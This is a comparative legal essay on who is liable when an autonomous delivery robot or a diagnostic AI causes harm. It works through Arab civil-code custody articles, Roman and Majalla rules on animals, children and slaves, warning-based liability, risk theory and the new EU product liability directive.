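A victim in Cairo, like one in Paris, does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but he first has to show that the thing that harmed him is either mechanical equipment or something that needs special care. A ladder is not a machine and does not normally need special care, so someone who fell off one would have to prove fault. A delivery robot is mechanical equipment, so article 178 covers it even if the judge thinks it harmless. A program that reads scans is harder to place because it is hardly a mechanical device, so the patient would have to argue both that it is a thing and that it needs special care.

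Other Arab codes adopted the same limit but differ on how a custodian can escape liability. Article 291 of Jordan's code covers the same two groups and exempts harm that nobody could have guarded against. Article 231 of Iraq's 1951 code is more lenient because it only presumes fault, so a custodian owes nothing if he proves that he took sufficient precautions.

The Saudi code has no separate category for machines. According to the official translation by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, Article 132 covers a machine only if it requires special care, either because of its nature or because a legal rule demands it.

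| Code and article | What it covers | What frees the custodian |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1242 | any thing | force majeure |
| Egypt, 178 | machines; things needing special care | a foreign cause beyond his control |
| Iraq, 231 | machines; things needing special care | proof of sufficient precautions |
| Jordan, 291 | machines; things needing special care | harm nobody could guard against |
| Emirates, 316 (until May 2026) | machines; things needing special care | harm nobody could avert |
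| Emirates, 271 (since June 2026) | machines; things needing special care | harm nobody can prevent |
| Saudi Arabia, 132 | things needing special care, by nature or by law | a reason beyond his control |

In the robot case, the Iraqi operator would avoid liability by producing its maintenance records. The same records would not help an Egyptian operator, because article 165 lists only events such as force majeure, a sudden accident, or the fault of the victim or a third party. The Jordanian and Emirati wording falls between the two, and a judge could interpret it either way.

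### Who the custodian is

Egypt's code does not define custody, so lawyers have relied on al-Sanhuri's commentary and on the courts. According to Abdou's *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE* (2025), al-Sanhuri saw custody liability as the legislature's response to industrial inventions. He thought that "things" meant physical objects, and that a custodian needed intentional and independent control over them.

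The first requirement seems to exclude software. The second, independent control, seems to exclude any machine that makes its own choices, because its owner does not direct each one. But al-Sanhuri probably required independent control to distinguish an employer from the employee who drives the employer's lorry. That distinction depends on which person is in charge, regardless of how closely the machine follows instructions.

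Article 134 of the Saudi code defines the custodian as the person with actual authority over the thing, directly or through someone else, "even if said person is non-discerning". The code presumes the owner is the custodian until someone establishes that custody has passed to another person.

Saudi law treats children under seven as lacking discernment. If a six-year-old in Riyadh breaks a neighbour's window with a stone, he has to pay under article 122 only if nobody else is liable or the person who is liable cannot pay, and the court then sets the amount. If he has inherited a fleet of delivery robots and one of them runs into the neighbour, he is the presumed custodian, and article 132 contains no such relief. The money would come out of the property his guardian manages.

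A child can have authority over a robot without being able to understand it. This helps the injured pedestrian, since an operator can hardly claim to lack authority just because it could not predict what the program would do.

The presumption that the owner has custody also helps, because to rebut it the owner must show that custody passed to someone else, such as a firm that rented the robot. Arguing that nobody controlled the robot does not show this, and the program cannot be the "another person" in article 134 because it is not a person.

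### The Emirati reform

The 1985 Emirati rule, article 316, covered anyone with "things under his control which require special care" or with mechanical equipment, according to the English version in UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree Law Concerning the Issuance of the Civil Transactions Law* (1985).

The old code imposed custody liability in article 316 for almost forty years but never explained what custody meant. Lawyers looking for the successor to article 316 may stop at article 268 of the new code, which defines the guardian of a thing. ATB Legal lists article 268 as new and adds that "no such general clause existed in 1985". This is true of the definition but not of custody liability itself.

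Article 268 defines the guardian as whoever has actual control of a thing, personally or through another, and presumes that this is the owner, much as the Saudi code does. It imposes no liability, so it does not replace article 316. The liability rule is in article 271, which in the English translation, *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law* (2025), applies to "things that require special care to prevent their harm, or mechanical machinery". The official Arabic text, UAE Legislation's *مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لسنة 2025 بإصدار قانون المعاملات المدنية* (2025), has the same limit. The Emirates have therefore not adopted the French rule for all things.

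The defences also remain. Article 271 exempts harm that "cannot be prevented", and article 249 relieves of liability anyone who proves an external cause beyond his control, such as force majeure or the act of a third party or of the victim. Special legislation takes precedence over both the chapter on harm and article 271.

The reform did change the neighbouring rules. Under the 1985 code, the keeper of an animal was liable only if he was in default or had done wrong. Now he is liable unless he proves an external cause, a phrase that article 271 does not use. Read literally, the new code may treat the keeper of an animal more strictly than the operator of a robot.

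Article 272 also expands people's right to act before anyone gets hurt. Under the old code, a person threatened by a building could require its owner to make it safe. The right now also covers animals, machinery and things that need special care. If a delivery robot keeps veering towards a shop door, the shopkeeper can require the operator to deal with it. If the operator does nothing, the shopkeeper can ask the court for permission to take the necessary measures at the operator's expense, and in an emergency can act without waiting for permission. Article 133 of the Saudi code is similar.

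Article 247 keeps the distinction between direct and indirect causes, so a pedestrian in Dubai can also argue that the operator caused the injury directly, using the robot as a tool.

Judges may still receive new claims under the old Article 316 in 2029. The victim of an accident in May 2026 normally has three years to sue from the day he learns of the harm and who is responsible.

### Abdou's case for the operator

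Abdou, of the University of Kalba's law college in the Emirates, has made the most detailed argument for treating the operator of an AI system as its custodian. He published it in December 2025, after the government issued the new code but before it took effect, and he wrote about article 316 of the old code.

He begins with the word "thing". Article 316 did not restrict it to physical things, and a general word keeps its general meaning unless a text limits it. He suggests that earlier writers read it narrowly because few people in 1985 could foresee software that makes contracts or steers a car. He also follows French authors who regard the limit to physical things as an unjustified habit of thought.

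The codes contain some support for this step that Abdou does not cite. Article 97 of the 1985 code allowed property rights in things that people possess "physically or constructively", and article 19 of the Saudi code allows financial rights in any "material or non-material thing". But these articles concern what people can own, and a drafter could accept that someone owns a patent without supposing that a patent could injure anyone. Article 27 of the Saudi code also refers rights in non-material things to their own special rules, which weakens the argument under Saudi law.

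Abdou cites a 2016 ruling of the Abu Dhabi Court of Cassation that defined custody as the authority to use, direct and control a thing for one's own benefit. In his view, nobody can exercise that kind of control over an autonomous system. He would replace this test with legal custody, a legal duty to look after the thing and keep it from causing harm. His model is intellectual property, which the law allows people to own without physical possession. The inventor of an AI system can run it or switch it off, go to court to protect it, and sell it.

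This is the weakest part of the argument. The powers Abdou lists belong to the inventor, but he wants to hold the operator liable, who may have only a licence. A firm that rents access to a program cannot sell it and would not normally sue to defend it. Abdou's better reason for choosing the operator is that the operator decides to run the system and can manage its risks, but that reason doesn't depend on the analogy with property.

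Article 268 of the new code refers to "actual control", which makes it harder for a judge to accept purely legal custody. But it also presumes that the owner has that control, so victims need Abdou's theory less, at least when the owner and the operator are the same firm.

Finally, Abdou argues that autonomous AI needs special care because it makes its own decisions, so its risks are hard to predict and it is dangerous by nature. He gives the example of AI-controlled traffic lights, where one failed sensor could lead to a disaster. He also infers from the EU AI Act's regulation of high-risk systems that European legislators consider all autonomous AI inherently dangerous.

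The inference is weak. The Act sorts systems by risk, which would be pointless if they were all dangerous in the same sense, and Abdou accepts that some of the risks are low. A system that recommends films is autonomous and can be unpredictable, but it is hard to say what special care it needs. The argument is stronger when applied to each kind of system separately. It is convincing for traffic lights, and probably for software that reads scans.

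None of the three steps is necessary for the delivery robot in the Emirates, because the robot is a physical object, its owner is the presumed guardian, and machinery falls under the article whether or not it needs special care. Abdou's theory matters mainly for pure software, as in the diagnosis case.

### When Abdou's operator escapes

Abdou requires a "positive intervention" by the system, which resembles the active role that French judges look for. If a visitor walks into a reception robot standing in a clearly marked place, the company owes nothing. But physical contact isn't essential. If a self-driving car swerves round an obstacle and an oncoming driver leaves the road to avoid it, that driver can claim against the car's operator.

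More surprisingly, Abdou counts a manufacturing defect and a programming error among the external causes that an operator can prove to escape liability. French courts do not treat a fault inside the thing as external. If a programming error counts, the operator in the robot case has an obvious defence, because the program made the robot swerve. The pedestrian would then have to pursue the developer, a difficulty that custody was supposed to spare him.

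Abdou also classifies the liability inconsistently. He first calls it no-fault liability, citing a 2019 Federal Supreme Court ruling that relied on the principle that whoever benefits from a thing bears its burdens. Later he describes it as presumed fault that comes close to strict liability. On both accounts the custodian can escape liability only through an external cause, so the label changes little in practice and the scope of that defence matters more.

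### Registration, insurance and a cap

Abdou does not think every victim can be compensated through custody, so he also proposes that manufacturers give each AI system an identification code, like a car's chassis number, and that a government agency keep a register of the codes. A victim could then find the operator, who would be liable in the first instance. The register would be more useful for a program that acts online, where a victim may not know who runs it, than for a robot with the company's name on its side.

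Operators would also have to buy insurance, at first only for high-risk systems, and would finance a guarantee fund for harm that neither liability nor insurance covers.

In return, the law would cap what an operator owes, except for intentional misconduct. Abdou borrows this from shipping, where an international convention limits liability for maritime claims. He argues that unlimited liability might drive operators out of the business, and that insurers are more willing to cover a risk with a known maximum.

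A cap of 30,000 would leave the pedestrian 10,000 short. The fund would probably pay the difference, since Abdou wants it to cover damage above the insured sum. Operators as a group would then still bear the whole 40,000, and the cap would only spread 10,000 of it across the industry. That is a reasonable way to handle a rare disaster, but it seems unnecessary for a pavement robot, because a single injury of this size is unlikely to ruin a firm that runs a fleet.

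The government would need a statute to introduce the cap. Article 257 of the new code voids any condition that excludes or reduces liability for a harmful act, so an operator could not cap its own liability with a notice on the robot.

### Writers who find control missing, and those who would amend the codes

Other Arab scholars accept custody only as a starting point. *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Autonomous Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a study from Imam Mohammad Ibn Saud Islamic University in Riyadh comparing Saudi, French and EU law, ranks article 132 as the most viable of the traditional rules, but notes that it is difficult to say who the custodian of an autonomous system is and what effective control over one would mean. It proposes a new Saudi framework, in which the firms involved would be jointly liable and the court would presume causation unless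 they disproved it. The framework would also classify systems by risk and require transparency, insurance for high-risk systems and a supplementary fund.

It is hard to tell who controls a program that several firms train and run together. This is less of a problem for the robot, because article 134 already names the owner and leaves him to identify someone else who had control. A special law would help most with software that has no obvious owner at the scene.

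*Towards a Legal Framework for Civil Liability of Smart Robots* makes a more modest proposal for Jordan. It suggests adding "artificial intelligence programmed activities" to article 291, making insurance compulsory, and requiring robots to be registered and licensed before use. The amendment would make clear that article 291 covers software, without relying on Abdou's argument about the word "thing". But it would not identify the custodian of such an activity, and unless the drafters also changed the exception for unavoidable harm, operators could still argue that nobody could have prevented what the program did. Al-Hiari and his co-authors would instead have Jordanian judges apply the general article on direct and indirect harm.

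Mahmoud and Obaid propose judging liability for learning systems by whether someone took enough precautions. Article 231 of the Iraqi civil code sets a similar test but makes the custodian prove his precautions, so an injured pedestrian has the best chance of compensation when the operator kept poor records.

Najla Abdul Majeed classifies robots as inanimate objects, as article 178 of the Egyptian civil code requires. But a court applying the code would favor the pedestrian more than she does, because article 178 does not require negligence.

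Some Arab writers drop the concept of the custodian and treat the operator as a "human deputy" who answers for the robot. This idea is closer to the law on employees than to the law on custody.

### Court decisions and readings of the text

Much of this debate rests on interpretation of the codes. The two Emirati rulings that Abdou cites establish general points about custody, and he does not present either as a case about AI. He also cites four American judgments to show that courts tend to hold liable the people who could have foreseen and prevented the harm. Those judgments come from a system with no custody article, so they offer little evidence of how an Emirati judge would interpret one.

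Disputes under article 316 can involve large sums but ordinary facts. *The Standard of Care for Special Care Objects and Equipment*, by the regional law firm Al Tamimi & Company, describes a fire at an oil company's storehouses that damaged neighbouring warehouses. The warehouses' insurer relied on article 316 to claim more than 40 million dirhams. Such cases can help show how judges approach special care and unavoidable harm, but not whether a program counts as a thing or who controls a system that keeps learning after delivery.

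Saudi scholars probably have even fewer rulings to work with, as their code has been in force only since late 2023. Predictions about how any of these articles will apply to AI are therefore arguments about what judges should do, and a single high court ruling could overturn them.

### The robot in Riyadh and Dubai

In Riyadh, the pedestrian first has to show that the robot requires special care. He can argue that a heavy object moving among people without a driver is dangerous by nature. The operator will reply that it travels at walking pace and is no more dangerous than a shopping trolley. The pedestrian's argument is stronger if a regulation requires robots to carry sensors or be supervised, because article 132 also covers things that need special care under a legal provision. Such a regulation would therefore make the operator easier to sue, even if it contained no rule on compensation.

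If the pedestrian succeeds on this point, he will probably recover the full 40,000. The operator owns the robot and is its presumed custodian, and an employee who watches it on a screen only exercises the operator's authority on its behalf. The program's unpredictable choice would not excuse the operator as a cause beyond its control, because the article exists for things that can escape control, and a custodian who could plead the thing's own behaviour would almost never pay. Blaming the developer would also fail, because article 125 refers to a third party's fault and nobody can show that the developer was at fault.

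If the judge decides that the robot needs no special care, the pedestrian must rely on the fault rule, under which he loses, or on article 135. That article makes a person who uses a public facility liable for preventable harm, so the pedestrian would have to show that the operator could have prevented the swerve, perhaps by having someone walk beside the robot.

A Dubai court would first check for special legislation. The emirate has had a law on autonomous vehicles since 2023, and the parties might dispute whether it extends to a robot on the pavement. If no special rule applies, article 271 covers the robot as machinery, and the pedestrian does not have to prove that the robot needs special care.

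The difficulty in Dubai comes at the next stage, with the exemption for harm that "cannot be prevented". The operator would argue that it took every known precaution and the robot swerved anyway. It could add that article 249 already deals with external causes, so the exemption must cover something more, and that the drafters required an external cause in the article on animals but not here. The pedestrian would cite the 2019 ruling and argue that a firm that profits from its robots should also answer for their accidents. He could add that the operator could have prevented the harm by keeping the robot indoors.

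The pedestrian probably has the better argument. The drafters kept the old exemption, which suggests they wanted judges to keep applying it as before, and according to Abdou, a custodian could escape liability under the old article only through an external cause. Still, if the article covers the robot, an operator with perfect records has a better chance of avoiding liability in Dubai than in Riyadh.

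Article 249 of the Emirati code is also wider on third parties, because it refers to their *act*, while the Saudi and Egyptian codes require their fault. An Emirati operator could therefore try to blame a careful developer by arguing that writing the program was an act. A judge should be slow to accept this, because the operator chose the program and put it into use on the street.

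## Animals, children and slaves as models for machines

The custody articles group a delivery robot with boilers and lorries. Jurists also had rules for beings that act on their own: animals, small children and slaves. Victims could seldom collect compensation from them, because an ox owns nothing, a child usually owns very little, and a Roman court would not hear a claim against a slave. Jurists therefore had to decide how much the owner, parent or master should pay, and writers on AI now borrow their answers.

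### The Roman owner's choice

The Twelve Tables, a Roman code of the fifth century BC, gave the owner of a four-footed animal that had done damage a choice between paying for the damage and handing over the animal. *Actio de pauperie* (Klausberger, 2025) explains how the purpose of this choice changed. At first the victim probably wanted the animal in order to take revenge on it. A Greek law attributed to Solon required the owner of a dog that had bitten someone to deliver it with a collar and a cord, and gave the victim no money. Later Roman jurists saw payment as the main duty and surrender as a limit on it, so an owner never lost more than the animal was worth.

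In Roman law, an owner could be liable for harm done by his animal however careful he had been. The jurist Ulpian wrote that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. The owner was liable only when a tame animal acted wildly without provocation, for example when a horse kicked someone who was stroking it. If the horse kicked because a man had wounded it, that man was liable instead. If mules upset their load because the driver had overloaded them, the driver was liable.

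The robot case resembles that of the horse that kicks the person stroking it, since nobody provoked the robot and nobody was careless. The Roman order of claims also makes sense for machines, with one change. In Rome, a claim against the man who wounded the horse replaced the claim against its owner. A pedestrian hurt by a hacked robot would need to keep the claim against the owner as well, because the police may never find the hacker.

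Surrender works badly for machines. If the robot is worth 5,000, the operator can hand it over and leave the pedestrian 35,000 short. Klausberger notes the same weakness in the Roman rule, since a nearly worthless animal could do great harm. Surrendering a dangerous ox removed the danger, but surrendering one robot doesn't, because the program that made it swerve also runs the rest of the fleet. In Roman law, the victim also had to sue whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, and the claim ended if the animal died first. Under that rule, an operator could escape the claim by scrapping the robot soon after the accident.

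Wild animals came under a separate edict. The person who kept a bear for public shows was liable for the harm it did, whether or not he owned it, and could not hand it over instead of paying. An operator who knows its machine is unpredictable is perhaps more like the bear's keeper than the horse's owner.

### Animals in the Majalla

Under Article 94 of the Majalla, nobody is liable for harm an animal does of its own accord. The maxim goes back to a saying of the Prophet. Article 929 applies it to owners, but an owner is liable if he sees his animal eating someone else's property and does nothing. If a quiet dog suddenly bites, its owner has not caused the harm, directly or indirectly.

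Article 94 alone would free the operator from liability, because nobody told the robot to swerve. However, people with animals are liable for more on the public highway. Under article 932, a rider pays if his horse collides with someone or strikes them with its forefeet or head. He does not pay for splashed mud, a swish of the tail or a kick from the hind legs, because he could not have prevented them. Article 933 applies the same rules to anyone leading or driving an animal. If a ridden animal tramples something, article 936 treats the rider as the direct cause and makes him pay in every case.

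At Doha, Ahmad al-Haddad compared the operator of an AI system to a rider. His comparison favours a pedestrian hit by a robot, because the accident resembles a collision with a ridden animal. But article 937 excuses a rider whose horse will not take the bit and who cannot hold its head, and the operator could argue that it had lost control of its program in the same way. The pedestrian can reply that the rider was holding the reins when the horse bolted, while nobody was controlling the robot.

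Article 935 may suit the robot better. It makes a person who turns an animal loose on the highway responsible for any injury it causes. A robot travelling with nobody beside it is much like a loose animal, and on that reading even a careful operator owes the 40,000. The operator's best defence is its permit, because article 934 relaxes the rule against stopping animals on the road in places set aside for them, such as horse markets. That defence is weaker on a pavement, because pedestrians may not expect robots the way people entering a horse market expect horses.

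On his own land, an owner owes nothing for a kick or a blow, so an accident in the operator's warehouse would come out differently. (One English version of article 930 has lost the word "not", but article 931 refers back to it as a rule of no liability.)

*Islamic Law and Traffic Safety* (Djebbar and Uddin, 2025) describes a rule that jurists applied to a driver whose loaded animal tears somebody's clothes. The driver owes nothing if he shouted a warning and the other person had room to move but stayed put. He pays if he never shouted or the person had nowhere to go. Under this rule, a robot's beep would protect its operator only if the pedestrian had time and space to step aside.

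### The biting dog and the leaning wall

The most useful exception in article 929 covers an animal known to be dangerous, such as a bull that gores or a dog that bites. If someone from the district or village warns the owner to tie it up and he lets it go loose, he must pay for the property it destroys.

Article 928 has a similar rule for walls. When a wall collapses and causes damage, its owner normally owes nothing, but he must pay if someone with the right to warn him had told him it was likely to fall and he had enough time to knock it down. If the wall threatens a neighbour's house, only someone who lives there can give the warning. If it threatens a private road, the warning must come from someone with a right of way. If it leans over the public highway, anyone can give it.

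Long before Islam, the Mesopotamian Laws of Eshnunna and Code of Hammurabi made the owner of an unruly ox liable if he knew about the danger and did nothing, as Klausberger points out. English judges later developed a similar rule for animals whose owners knew of their vicious habits.

### Modern animal rules

Several modern codes have moved away from article 94. Article 130 of the Saudi code, as translated by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, makes the custodian of an animal liable for any harm it causes unless the harm came from something beyond his control. The victim does not have to show that the custodian had been warned or was careless.

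The Emirates moved from fault to a similar presumption on 1 June 2026, with article 269 of their new code. ATB Legal rates this as a high-impact change. Article 270 applies the same presumption to collapsing buildings, but the guardian can also avoid liability by proving that poor maintenance, age or a defect did not cause the collapse. This reverses article 928, which protected the owner of a wall from liability until somebody complained.

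The effect of comparing a robot to an animal therefore depends on which animal law applies. Under the Majalla the comparison may free the operator from liability, while under Saudi law it would make the operator liable. It would even help an injured pedestrian in Saudi Arabia more than article 132 does, because article 130 covers every animal, while article 132 covers only things that need special care. But a judge could hardly use the comparison to avoid that limit, which the legislature wrote for things.

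Vermeys suggests adapting a Quebec rule on animals by replacing the word "animal" with "algorithm". The rule makes an animal's owner liable even if the animal has strayed or escaped, along with anyone using it at the time. Someone who buys Amazon's Echo speaker does not own Alexa, the program inside, so Amazon would be liable for harm Alexa caused. In the robot case, the software company would be liable as owner and the operator as user. Vermeys expects Quebec's existing article on things to produce a similar result, but it would not for a careful operator, because it frees a custodian who proves that he was not at fault.

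His proposal shows that the animal comparison leaves out the developer. Animal law has an owner and a keeper, but no one who designed the behaviour, could have tested it and can still change it after the sale.

### Children

Under article 916 of the Majalla, a child who destroys someone's property must pay for it from his own property. If he has none, the victim must wait until the child can pay, and cannot claim from the guardian, because the guardian did not cause the damage. The child is the debtor because, like the newborn who owes the builder, he has a *dhimma* of his own.

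In French law, Article 1242, which also contains the custody rule, makes parents liable for damage done by their minor children. In the *Bertrand* case of 1997, a twelve-year-old on a bicycle collided with a motorcyclist. The Cour de cassation held that only force majeure or the victim's own fault could free the father from liability, so he could not defend himself by proving that he had brought the boy up well. In 2001 the court added that parents can be liable even when the child was not at fault.

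The Saudi code takes a middle position. Article 129 makes anyone with a duty to supervise a child liable for the harm the child does, unless the supervisor proves that they took reasonable care or that such care would not have prevented the harm. Under article 122, a child too young for discernment pays only as a last resort. A supervisor who has paid can claim the money back from the child to the extent that the child is liable.

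In the Emirates, the old code let a judge order a child's supervisor to pay if the judge saw a reason to. The new code makes supervisors liable unless they prove that they supervised properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. Under the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law*, the duty to supervise passes to the teacher while the child is at school, or to the person supervising the child in a craft.

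The transfer of responsibility from parent to teacher carries over well to machines. If an operator rents its robot to a restaurant for a week and the restaurant decides where the robot goes, responsibility could pass to the restaurant. The operator would still answer for a fault the restaurant could not see.

The rule on a child's debt does not carry over to the robot. Under Article 916 the victim must wait for payment, because children grow up and earn money. The robot will never earn any for itself, so the pedestrian would never be paid, and the operator's right to reclaim the money from the robot would be worthless.

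Parents also have a better claim to leniency than operators do. They do not have children for profit, and society wants them to let a child ride a bicycle and learn from mistakes. An operator chose to buy its machines, profits from them and can switch them off. If French law holds parents liable without fault, it is hard to argue that a delivery firm deserves more protection. The care defence in the Saudi code is easier to justify for a parent than for an operator.

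The Al-Azhar study *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* compares AI systems to both animals and legal dependants. It concludes that AI systems currently have no legal capacity and that their manufacturers, programmers, owners and operators can be liable. It finds nothing in fiqh that prevents giving AI a limited capacity or a financial personality later, an idea close to the partial legal capacity that some German lawyers favour.

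### Slaves

Roman law treated a slave as property, but slaves ran shops, sailed ships and made contracts. The law had separate rules for the wrongs they committed and the business they did.

If a slave stole or did damage, the master could either pay or hand the slave over, as with an animal. The jurist Gaius thought it unjust for a slave's wickedness to cost the master more than the slave's value. A master who had ordered the wrong, or who knew about it and could have stopped it, could not hand the slave over instead of paying and was liable for the whole amount. Unlike an animal, the slave must also have committed a wrong in the legal sense. A court that applied this model to a robot would therefore have to judge the robot's conduct, as it would under Teubner's proposal.

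A Roman master could let a slave do business with a fund called the *peculium*, which legally still belonged to the master. A trader who had dealt with the slave could sue the master, but normally only for the value of the fund, less what the slave owed the master, plus anything the master had gained from the deal. Suppose a slave with a fund of 3,000 owed his master 1,000 and bought goods for 10,000. If the master had gained nothing from the purchase, the seller could collect 2,000. If the master had emptied the fund to cheat creditors, the court counted the missing money as still there. The master's liability grew with his involvement, and he owed the full price of a deal he had authorised.

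Fiqh had a similar figure, the slave whose master allowed him to trade (*ma'dhun*). In the Hanafi school, the slave's trading debts attached to him, so creditors could have him sold unless the master paid. Hanafi jurists also held that permission for one kind of trade covered every kind, which protected traders who could not know what the master had told him in private.

A trader could give an AI agent a fund of 3,000, as masters gave funds to slaves. Suppliers could check the balance before accepting an order, and neither side would risk an unlimited loss. But a slave had a reason to look after his fund, because he might one day buy his freedom with it. An AI agent has no such stake, so the fund would limit the trader's loss without making the agent more careful. The fund would also be no help to a pedestrian injured by a robot, who never agreed to deal with the robot and could not check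 its balance.

Borrowing liability rules from slavery needs a justification because the law treated human beings as things. Vermeys calls the institution repugnant but thinks its liability rules are logical once separated from their history. A slave had no money to compensate a victim but the master did, and the same is true of an autonomous system and its owner. The injustice of slavery lay in denying people the status of persons, and making an owner answer for a delivery robot does not repeat it because the robot is not a person.

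The law of slavery is an unreliable guide because its rules on owners' liability varied. Vermeys cites an 1835 Tennessee case that describes masters as liable for every trespass by a slave, with or without their knowledge. In other American states, owners were not liable for a slave's deliberate wrongs. The comparison also encourages people to imagine the machine as a captive human, and Vermeys warns against letting metaphors lead people to humanise these systems.

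Lawyers can get the same accounting from less troubling sources, such as company law. Under article 51 of the Saudi code, a guardian can hand a fifteen-year-old part of the teenager's own property and authorise him to trade with it, and the law then treats him as an adult for those dealings. The main difference is that the teenager owns the money, while an AI agent's fund would still belong to the agent's owner.

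### The case for the warned operator

The rule about warnings is the strongest part of these models because it does not depend on what kind of thing a robot is. The Majalla treats the owners of a bull and a wall in nearly the same way once somebody has warned them, although only the bull moves by its own will. A judge could apply the rule to a robot without deciding whether the robot is a tool, an animal or something new.

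Holding the operator liable after a warning also satisfies people who think that only wrongdoers should pay. Once warned that the robot veers towards doorways, the operator could stop it but leaves it running. A French or Chinese judge would call that fault, and a Muslim jurist would probably call it transgression. Even Shauqi Allam, who would hold a user liable only for carelessness, would have little reason to excuse this operator. The case is also easier to prove, since the pedestrian needs a dated complaint rather than an explanation of the program.

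The rule is stronger for robots than for dogs in one respect, because robots can share a program. When one robot swerves because of its program, the operator learns something about every robot running it, whereas a dog owner learns only about the dog that bit. A complaint about one robot should therefore count as a warning about the fleet, at least until an update changes the relevant part of the program.

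The operator also needs less time to respond to a complaint than the owner of a wall, who has to find workmen. A firm that can stop its robots remotely needs a few minutes to read the message and act. The operator probably still has a defence if the accident happens five minutes after the complaint arrives, but not if it happens several hours later.

One objection is that firms will avoid warnings by making it hard to complain. A strict reading of Article 929 gives them a reason to, because it requires both a dangerous animal and a warning from a neighbour for liability. Courts should not apply that strict reading to machines. An operator whose own logs record ten near-misses knows more about the danger than any neighbour could tell it. The rule exists because the owner knew of the danger and could have prevented it, and the logs prove that knowledge just as well as a warning would.

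The warning must also be specific. A letter complaining that robots are dangerous does not identify anything the operator can fix. A shopkeeper's report that a robot veers towards doorways would not count as a warning about its brakes if they later failed and someone was injured.

### The robot before and after a complaint

In the first version of the robot case, nobody noticed anything wrong before the robot hit the pedestrian. In the second, a shopkeeper told the operator on Monday that the robot swerves near doorways, the operator did nothing, and on Thursday the robot swerved in a doorway and hit the pedestrian. Several of these rules cover only property damage, or only living beings, so the table shows what the pedestrian would recover if a court extended them to the robot.

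| Model | Before any complaint | After the ignored complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Roman animal | the robot, worth 5,000 | 40,000, for the owner's own fault |
| Majalla animal | nothing, or 40,000 if the operator "turned it loose" | 40,000 |
| Saudi animal (article 130) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Majalla child (article 916) | nothing | nothing, unless the operator's own inaction counts as a wrong |
| French parents | 40,000 | 40,000 |
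| Saudi supervisor (article 129) | nothing, if the operator proves care | 40,000 |
| Roman slave | the robot, worth 5,000, if its conduct counts as a wrong | 40,000 |

The pedestrian gets full compensation under nearly every model if the injury happens after the complaint. For an injury before it, compensation ranges from nothing to 40,000, depending on whether the law makes the owner or the victim bear the loss from unexplained accidents. The warning rule can't settle that question because it doesn't help the first person a robot injures.

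A warning does more in the diagnosis case. Suppose a radiologist tells the hospital in March that its system misses tumours in one kind of scan, but the hospital keeps using it for those scans. A patient whose tumour the system misses in May has a good claim, even in countries where hospitals are liable only for fault. In classical Hanafi law, a warning about a dangerous wall had to reach someone with the power to demolish it, so telling a tenant was not enough. The hospital cannot repair the software, but it can stop using it for those scans. The radiologist should also write to the developer, because only the developer can correct the system for every other hospital.

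## Risk and defective products

Lawyers need a reason other than wrongdoing to make a careful operator pay the first person its robot injures, when no one has complained before. The usual reason is risk, the principle that whoever creates a danger, or profits from it, should bear the losses it causes other people.

### Risk as a reason to pay

Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand, the French professors whose ideas contributed to the custody rule, both published versions of this argument in 1897, with industrial accidents in mind. A large machine shop will maim some of its workers over the years, however careful the owner is. Those injuries are a cost of production, like coal, and the owner who sells the product should pay for them. The French workplace accident statute of 1898 adopted the idea as a compromise. An injured worker no longer had to prove fault, but the statute fixed his compensation,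 so a man who could never work again received two-thirds of his wage.

Later writers separated two versions of liability for risk. In the first, a person is liable because he profits from the activity. In the second, he is liable because he created the risk, whether or not he earns anything from it. If a city library delivers books by robot for free, a pedestrian hit by the robot might get nothing under the first version, though his injury is the same as one caused by a commercial robot. The second version avoids this but is very broad, since almost everything people do creates some risk, including the pedestrian's choice to be there. The best reply is probably that the pedestrian faces most of the danger, since a 30-kilogram robot can break his leg and he can do little more than scratch it.

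German law accepts the same idea, but only for activities named in a statute. Prussia made railways liable without fault in 1838, and a statute of 1909 did the same for the keepers of motor vehicles. Lawyers call this *Gefährdungshaftung*, liability for a danger. The activity is lawful, and the duty to compensate is in effect a condition of being allowed to carry it on. Most of the statutes cap the amount of compensation. German courts refuse to extend these statutes by analogy, so they cover a delivery drone, which is an aircraft, but perhaps not a delivery robot.

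To close gaps of this kind, the Commission's expert group recommended in 2019 strict liability for operators of technology that carries an increased risk of harm to others, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces.

### The maxims on benefit and burden

Three maxims in the Majalla resemble risk theory. Article 85 treats the enjoyment of a thing as compensation for bearing its loss. Article 87 requires anyone who enjoys a thing to accept its disadvantages, and article 88 states that "the burden is in proportion to the benefit".

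The Majalla illustrates article 85 with a man who buys an animal, uses it, finds a defect and returns it. The seller cannot charge him for the use, because the buyer would have borne the loss if the animal had died before its return. In the standard illustrations of the other two maxims, a borrower who has had free use of a thing pays the cost of returning it, and co-owners pay for repairs according to their shares. In each case the maxim determines who bears a cost among parties already connected by a contract or common property, and no passer-by is involved.

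Other articles of the Majalla support this narrow reading. Under article 94, a man who drinks his cow's milk does not have to pay for whatever the cow tramples, as he would if article 87 made owners liable to strangers. Article 91 likewise frees from liability a man who digs a well on his own land, although he benefits from the water.

Modern writers who want a basis in fiqh for strict liability often read article 87 more widely and place it beside the French theory. They have some support in the 2019 ruling that Abdou cites, where the Emirati Federal Supreme Court used the article's maxim to explain custody liability. But article 316 of the old civil code already imposed that liability, and the court used the maxim to justify it. This seems to be the right use. A judge can rely on the maxim to interpret an article, as the pedestrian in Dubai would ask him to do with the exemption for unpreventable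 harm, but it is a weak basis for liability where no article imposes any.

Article 88 could be more useful when several firms are liable. If the robot earns the operator 6,000 a year and the software company 2,000 in licence fees, dividing liability by benefit would make the operator pay 30,000 of the pedestrian's 40,000 and the software company 10,000. This is somewhat arbitrary, but a court can read the firms' earnings from their accounts, and it cannot do that with each firm's contribution to the swerve.

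### The European directive on defective products

The maker of the robot profits from it too. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability directive for products that come onto the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December). The old directive still governs earlier products. If a maker supplies an operator with some robots in November 2026 and others in January 2027, pedestrians hurt by the same flaw will have different rights depending on which batch the robot came from.

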